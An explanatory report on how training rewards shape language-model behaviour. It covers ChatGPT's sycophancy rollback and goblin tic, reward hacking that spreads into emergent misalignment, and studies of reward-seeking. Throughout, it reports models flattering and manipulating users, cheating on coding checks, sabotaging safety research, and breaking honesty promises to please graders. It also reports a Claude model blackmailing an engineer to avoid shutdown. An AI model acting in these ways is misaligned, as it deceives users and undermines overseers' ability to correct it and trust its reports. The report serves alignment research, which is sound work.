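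The researchers surveyed 30 published papers on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to establish that its method succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another 12 reported better quality in the policy's own answers but did not check for a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's quality.

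One of the retested methods adjusts scores using an estimated relationship between length and reward. Across all answers to a set of everyday requests, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy has to choose between answers to the same request, and among those, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before the adjustment. On mathematics problems, the method lowered the accuracy of the selected answers by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model.

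Fein and colleagues' linear correction did better in the same comparison. It improved results on the everyday requests for four of the five reward models and worsened them for the fifth. The tests did not measure whether confidence or sycophancy had changed.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers try a repaired reward model on at least two base models, using either best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. Sycophancy is on the list because it also varies with length. Eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore favour siding with the user, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

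## Two ChatGPT updates in which a reward signal went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. A year later, it explained why its newer models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI traced both problems to rewards used in training. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time of the first problem, so these failures reached far more people than an experiment would. OpenAI is the only source for most of the details because it has not published the rewards or the data.

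### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

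OpenAI trains these updates on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving fresher data and memory, which lets the model draw on what it knows about a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

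An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.2 lower than plain ones, and each of three changes raises the score of flattering answers by 0.08. The base model flatters 10% of the time, and β is 0.1. Under the primary reward alone, the optimal policy flatters 1.5% of the time, and adding any one of the changes raises this to 3.2%. With all three, flattery has a net advantage of 0.04 and its frequency rises to 14%. Someone who tested the changes separately would have seen only the small rise to 3.2%.

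OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, explains that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of test questions, has experts talk to it, and checks its safety. It then runs an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old version. The new model generally did well on the fixed tests, but none of the fixed tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The A/B test suggested that people liked the new model.

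Some of the expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed this unease against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so flattery could improve both the reward and the test results. The fixed tests could have provided independent evidence only if one of them had measured flattery.

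An experiment at Meta gives some idea of the sizes involved. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would mark a message with a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. The reward model was good at this. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received in live tests. The researchers then added this reward to two others, for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3:

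| Weight on the heart reward | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the largest weight therefore began to say goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. Anyone who judged the three versions by hearts alone would have released that one. Han and colleagues preferred the moderate weight. They also scored helpfulness separately, so they could see that the largest weight reduced it.

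### What raters and users prefer

Well before the update, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that all of them were sycophantic. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether human feedback might be responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons for 23 features. Other things being equal, people tended to choose answers that matched the user's views, and this was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. They also tended to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

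In another test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each false answer from 4,096 attempts.

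The raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes show that a good argument for something false can fool people, not that people enjoy flattery. Someone who rates ChatGPT's answer about their own beliefs or behaviour may well be fooled by the argument and also enjoy the flattery.

When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers deferred less to users' wrong suggestions. But as Claude 2 was trained with reinforcement learning, it increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated more of their mistakes.

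In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later separated deserved agreement from sycophancy by having a language model grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. They studied Anthropic's comparisons, the Community Alignment data and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put questions to two models and pick the better answer.

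| Source of the comparisons | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Difference | Difference for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers were equally agreeable. These ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The researchers conclude that the claim that raters generally like flattery is too broad, because the preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where the user was right. The most important exception here is Chatbot Arena, whose voters clearly favoured agreement with mistaken claims about moral or personal matters. Like ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, these voters judge answers to their own questions.

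Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. If a reward model attributed the whole difference in Anthropic's data to agreement itself, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35. With the Community Alignment data, it would multiply them by 2.7. These figures probably overstate the danger, since much of the agreement was deserved.

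However, most sycophancy may not come from preference data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

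This suggests that a developer who removed the thumbs reward would still have a somewhat sycophantic model. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, which concerns a sudden change between two versions of one product. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the example data was written by larger models that had been through preference training. Raters' preferences could have reached the small models through that data.

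ChatGPT's user memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It had expected the April update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it promised to tell users about small updates and their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

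Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem had no easy fix and that fully solving it would take more substantial changes to how developers build and train models. OpenAI later changed the training, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* cites a system card that describes a reward signal meant to reduce sycophancy. Developers need to check whether such a reward shifts the model towards some other bias, as a length penalty can.

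Long-term satisfaction may be a better target than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, but people can remain satisfied with advice that harms them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, in which eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people surer that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. They still preferred and trusted the assistants that validated them.

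Ratings of real conversations fit this pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. One example was a chatbot confirming a user's elaborate story of persecution. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. The data can't show whether users liked these conversations because of the harmful part.

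OpenAI also faced commercial pressure in the other direction. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained about losing GPT-4o's personality. In October, chief executive Sam Altman announced that a new version would behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

### A reward for nerdiness

After the rollback, OpenAI also promised to let users choose from several default personalities. One that it later offered, "Nerdy", led to the second incident. In its system prompt, OpenAI told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained the model with a reward for following this style, and that reward turned out to favour metaphors about creatures.

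The first clear signs came in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

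Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If an internet trend had been the cause, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

OpenAI then audited the rewards by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI has not explained why the reward scored them higher.

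### How the goblins spread

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared without it. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the prompt through training. As creature words became more common in answers with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it.

This can happen because one network produces all the answers, so adjusting it for one kind of prompt can change how it responds to others. The formula for the optimal policy does not include this effect. It applies to each prompt separately, so a word that gets no extra reward under an ordinary prompt should not become more common there.

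Training data then gave the habit a second way to spread. Developers often reuse a model's answers, including those produced during reinforcement learning, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to imitate them, and it produces more goblins for the round after that. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

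How far such a loop goes depends on how much of the data comes from earlier models. Suppose people use a word in 1 of every 10,000 answers, reinforcement learning triples its frequency, and each new model starts by imitating data that is half human and half written by its predecessor. The word appears in 3 of 10,000 answers from the first model, 6 from the second and 10.5 from the third, and it keeps spreading. If only a fifth of the data comes from the predecessor, the frequency levels off at 6. In this simple picture, growth continues without a limit of this kind when

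share of data written by the previous model × increase from reinforcement learning > 1

Removing the reward stops the word's overuse from growing but does not eliminate it immediately. With half the data coming from the previous model, each new model would still have half of that model's excess. Developers can remove the excess faster by filtering the data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. The reward and the unfiltered data could both have contributed, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates their effects.

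For Codex, OpenAI resorted to telling GPT-5.5 not to talk about goblins and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice in the published system prompt. It suppresses the words without changing what the model learned, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the goblin references back.

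The two incidents need different remedies. More thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the same users would have made the reward for GPT-4o more precise without making it a better guide to their interests. The references to goblins would have been a minor oddity if they had appeared only for people who chose a playful personality. In the goblin case, developers need to check how a reward affects answers outside its intended setting. The problem becomes serious when the behaviour that spreads is misconduct.

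### Counting a word and judging an answer

Anyone with a collection of ChatGPT's answers can count how often the word "goblin" appears and break the count down by model, personality and date. OpenAI used such counts to trace the habit to one reward. But it first had to know which word to look for, and it knew that because a researcher had happened to notice it.

A list of words can't measure sycophancy in the same way, because "You're right" is a good answer to someone who is right. According to Wu and colleagues, phrase counts capture the surface of the language, while a test for sycophancy has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

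Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. Yang and colleagues measured how often SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The rate fell from 65.9% before fine-tuning to 42.6% in the finished model. Over the same training, its score rose from 41.2% to 74.5% on a test of social flattery, such as validating people who had behaved badly. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that the model was becoming less sycophantic.

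This difference also affects what outsiders can check. Users noticed both problems, and the Codex prompt confirmed that OpenAI was trying to suppress mentions of goblins. But OpenAI reported the rise in these mentions only as percentages, without saying how common they had been before. It published no measurement of the increase in GPT-4o's sycophancy, and said only that the thumbs reward had "likely" amplified the shift. Outsiders can't test that explanation without the rewards and their weights.

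A subtler version of the first incident might escape users' notice as well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little or no increase, and an A/B test of such a chatbot would show that both the users it encouraged and everyone else were satisfied. However, the users were language models and the researchers designed the situations so that manipulation would earn better ratings, so we can't infer from this study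 how often the problem occurs in real products.

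## Narrow training that changed a model's conduct elsewhere

ChatGPT's references to goblins spread from one personality to the others, and misconduct can spread in a similar way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on programming tasks where it could earn the reward by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave on unrelated tests, for instance by trying to sabotage AI safety work.

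When training on one narrow kind of misconduct makes a model behave badly much more widely, researchers call it emergent misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* recounts that Betley and colleagues had already produced the effect by training models to imitate insecure code. Those models then gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved. Anthropic's model learned to cheat because its training rewarded cheating, which could easily happen by accident.

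In the experiment, the model first learned about certain ways to cheat, either from artificial documents that resembled ordinary training text or from a prompt that described the cheats. It then trained on programming tasks that Anthropic uses to train its own models. An automatic check rewarded programs that passed its tests, but a cheat could make it report success for a program that did not work. Finally, the researchers measured the model's conduct on six other evaluations. The reward was flawed on the programming tasks, as it was for the feeding robot, but it never applied to the six evaluations, so the model had not been rewarded for misbehaving there.

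### Weaker results in open models

Outsiders have no access to Claude's weights or to Anthropic's training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, therefore repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When a prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most versions of the training. When the knowledge came only from about 70,000 artificial documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The researchers ran each Olmo model twice:

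| Model trained on documents, then on programming tasks | Misconduct, average of six tests | Misconduct on the test of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the misconduct occurred in one test, without which the first run's average would be about 2%. The larger model misbehaved significantly more than a control model that had the same training with the cheats blocked. The result for the smaller model was less clear, because its control had also drifted towards misconduct.

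The documents alone increased misconduct in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase. Some of the change in the open models may therefore come from the documents about cheating rather than from rewards for cheating.

Other attempts also suggest that the spread depends on the model. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new cheats in new environments but did not become more broadly misaligned. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, based on about 750 programming problems, reports that cheating spread from one problem to another much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

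Ordinary safety training can miss misconduct of this kind. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat. But when Claude 4 could act on its own in a fictional office, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

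### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Golechha and colleagues noticed that how far the misbehaviour spread seemed to depend on how a model reasoned about its cheating. Without a KL penalty, Olmo 32B discussed the cheat openly in its reasoning. With a penalty of β = 0.02, it still cheated, but it more often wrote as if it were solving the problem honestly, and it misbehaved less on the other tests. The researchers suspect that the model trained with the penalty had memorised a trick without treating it as a decision to cheat.

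If a model's view of its own conduct affects whether bad behaviour spreads to other tasks, changing that view should limit the spread. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behaviour, then removing the instruction when the model is deployed. Because the model is following instructions when it cheats, learning to cheat should be less likely to make it dishonest elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this method reduced the other misconduct that models showed after learning to cheat.

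Permission to cheat may also work for a simpler reason. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt, and training raises this to 99%. Training has then multiplied the odds of cheating by 9,801, from 1:99 to 99:1. If permission makes the model cheat half the time from the start, training has to multiply the odds only by 99. Now suppose that training also multiplies the odds of some other misconduct, which began at 1%, by the square root of the factor for cheating. That misconduct rises to 50% without permission and to 9% with it. These numbers are invented, but they show how an instruction can limit the side effects of training by making the model cheat more before training starts, so that training changes the model less.

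The evidence on how well inoculation works is mixed. In the open-model experiments, a prompt asking the model to cheat produced the highest average misconduct of any prompt tried, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. When a reader pointed this out, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

Good behaviour under ordinary prompts may also be misleading. According to the full title of *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide emergent misalignment "behind contextual triggers". After inoculation, any prompt that resembles the permission given in training could be a trigger.

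### Rewarding good conduct in realistic conversations

OpenAI researchers asked whether good conduct can also spread, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations that called for each trait in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, while most of the robots are working. In a good answer, the model looks for a way to do this without updating the whole fleet's software for a cosmetic gain.

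Each conversation had its own marking criteria, which determined the reward. The conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model had the same amount of training, but only on ordinary data. On new conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.61 and the comparison model scored 0.41.

The researchers then used 53 other tests, on subjects such as deception, cheating and medical advice. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. Sixteen of the tests used material from real conversations with OpenAI's products. The model did better on 14 of those, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points.

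To see how far the conduct could spread, the researchers trained another model only on conversations about health. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A model trained on everything except health and science also gave better answers about health.

The conversations alone did not produce these gains. With the original reward, the model improved on seven of ten representative tests, but when the researchers kept the conversations and instead rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, it showed no significant improvement on any of them.

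Some of the improvement came from the model refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

They also tried to undo the training. They fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice, did the same to a model that had not been through reinforcement learning, and measured how far each one's scores fell:

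| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after training on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model trained on the traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't show that the traits were responsible. The other model had done no reinforcement learning, so a long run of any kind of reinforcement learning might have made good conduct harder to undo. The earlier comparisons don't have this problem, because both models had equal amounts of reinforcement learning.

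Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiment with open models and their own data. They reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, including better conduct in fields the training left out, but got much weaker results on other models. They suggest that their data may not have been good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

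### Examples of good behaviour and reasons for it

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of stopping the blackmail. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The most obvious remedy was to train it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI system behaved well:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in the three dilemmas |
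|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed a model refusing a temptation much like those in the test, yet the training had little effect. Most of the improvement came from adding an explanation of why the model refused. The advice was less similar to the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, but it worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and without this step misconduct was 19%.

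The methods differed more on a separate automated audit of the models' behaviour in other situations. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct there, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on artificial dilemmas brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on cases like the test therefore stops the test from detecting a problem that is still there.

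Anthropic also tried training on documents that contained no conversations to imitate. Some discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Together, the documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate set of runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

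Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training covers too little, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text. In their view, it treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as AI systems in such stories often do. In support, they found that the model misbehaved considerably more when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

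### The value or the grader's approval

All these experiments measure good conduct by the score a grader gives it, and the grader is usually another model. As with the maze agents, two different goals would earn the same reward, here being honest and working out what the grader will reward. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards determine what it does.

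Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two motives by training two copies of a model on artificial documents that describe opposite preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. If the copies then behave differently, each doing what it believes the grader wants, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers use training rather than a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or recognise a test.

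They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor to be honest and then finds that it can complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
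|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. Without any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% case, so its honesty came from the belief that the grader wanted honesty.

The researchers also ran a more neutral version about programming style, such as which of two equivalent constructions to use. They always set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation that favoured the opposite choice. OpenAI explains that they did this because documents might change a model's behaviour merely by drawing attention to a construction. Averaged over 14 tests, the model sided with the grader more and more as training went on. When the researchers left the grader out and set the other three against each other, the model's choices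 changed little during training, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

Learning to cheat seems to strengthen reward-seeking. The researchers compared a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to cheat with the original. Changing what the models believed about the grader shifted the cheating version's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. However, reward-seeking does not fully explain emergent misalignment, because it is hard to see which grader a model would expect to please by framing a colleague.

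The o3 versions never reached the public, and the size of the trend varied between tests. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the same method to published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This is one small project on one model, but it shows that reinforcement learning with automatic checks does not always produce reward-seeking. OpenAI has not published o3's training data, so outsiders can't easily find out which difference between o3 and Olmo 3 explains the different results.

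### What more varied training would favour

One possible difference is the variety of the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, even a strategy that starts out very rare can prevail if the training is varied enough.

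A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that training lasts 1,000 steps, and each step multiplies the odds of any strategy that works in the current environment by 1.01. A model can succeed through a habit that works in only one environment, or by working out what the grader wants. The second strategy works everywhere but starts out 10,000 times less common. With a single environment, the odds of both grow by a factor of about 21,000, so the habit remains 10,000 times more common. If the steps are split evenly among 100 environments, each local habit is reinforced for ten steps and grows by about 10%. The general strategy is reinforced for all 1,000 and ends up almost twice as common as any one habit.

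The CoinRun agent learned the right goal when it was trained on more varied levels. But Højmark and colleagues warn that adding more kinds of training data may not remove reward-seeking, because the grader decides the reward in every environment, so approval and reward always coincide in training. Training a reward-seeking model against the misconduct it shows may only teach it what graders reward in those cases.

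The same calculation applies to honesty, which is also a general strategy wherever graders reward it. This may partly explain why variety helped Anthropic. When Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions and descriptions of unneeded tools to chats, conduct in the fictional dilemmas improved faster. If honesty and approval-seeking earn the same reward everywhere, variety won't favour either one, and the outcome depends largely on which was more common at the start. That would be a reason to give a model documents about good character before reinforcement learning begins. Mistaken graders also become more dangerous, because every reward for a convincing falsehood strengthens approval-seeking and weakens honesty.

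### Selecting a character the model already knows

Much of this evidence can be read optimistically. Before a language model receives any reward, it learns to predict a vast amount of human writing about honesty, kindness and fairness. On this reading, it therefore already represents human values, and training only has to select them. The persona selection model, which Jagadeesh and colleagues draw on, is a version of this idea. It holds that a pretrained model can play many characters, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant.

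This would explain why so little data can have such wide effects. Three million tokens of advice would be far too few to teach ethics from scratch, but they could be enough to show the model which character to play. A character who cares about patients is also likely to write honest code, and one who cheats may well lie about other things. It would also explain why the reasons for an action mattered more than the action, since many characters would refuse to blackmail someone, including one who refuses only because it expects to be caught.

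Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less hopeful in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits results that the optimistic reading leaves out. Safety training in chats did not carry over to a model with tools, and training on dilemmas did not carry over to the audit. Even among OpenAI's own models, scores on different alignment tests were only weakly related, with an average correlation of about 0.11. If a single good character determined the scores on all the tests, we would expect a much stronger correlation.

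The two views can both be right if a model can play several characters and the context determines which one it plays. Training would then make the good character more likely mainly in contexts that resemble the training. Two of Kutasov and colleagues' findings suggest this. One is the effect of Claude's name, and the other is that, even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

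Developers also can't yet reliably tell which training data will lead a model to adopt which character. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned by imitating another model's answers and had picked up a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the tendency, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. The remaining data was evidently enough to pass the tendency on, although the researchers could not identify which examples did so.

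A model can represent human values without acting on them. A model whose goal is to please its graders must also represent those values to predict what the graders will approve of. The late version of o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that finishing the task conflicted with its promise to be honest, and broke the promise anyway.
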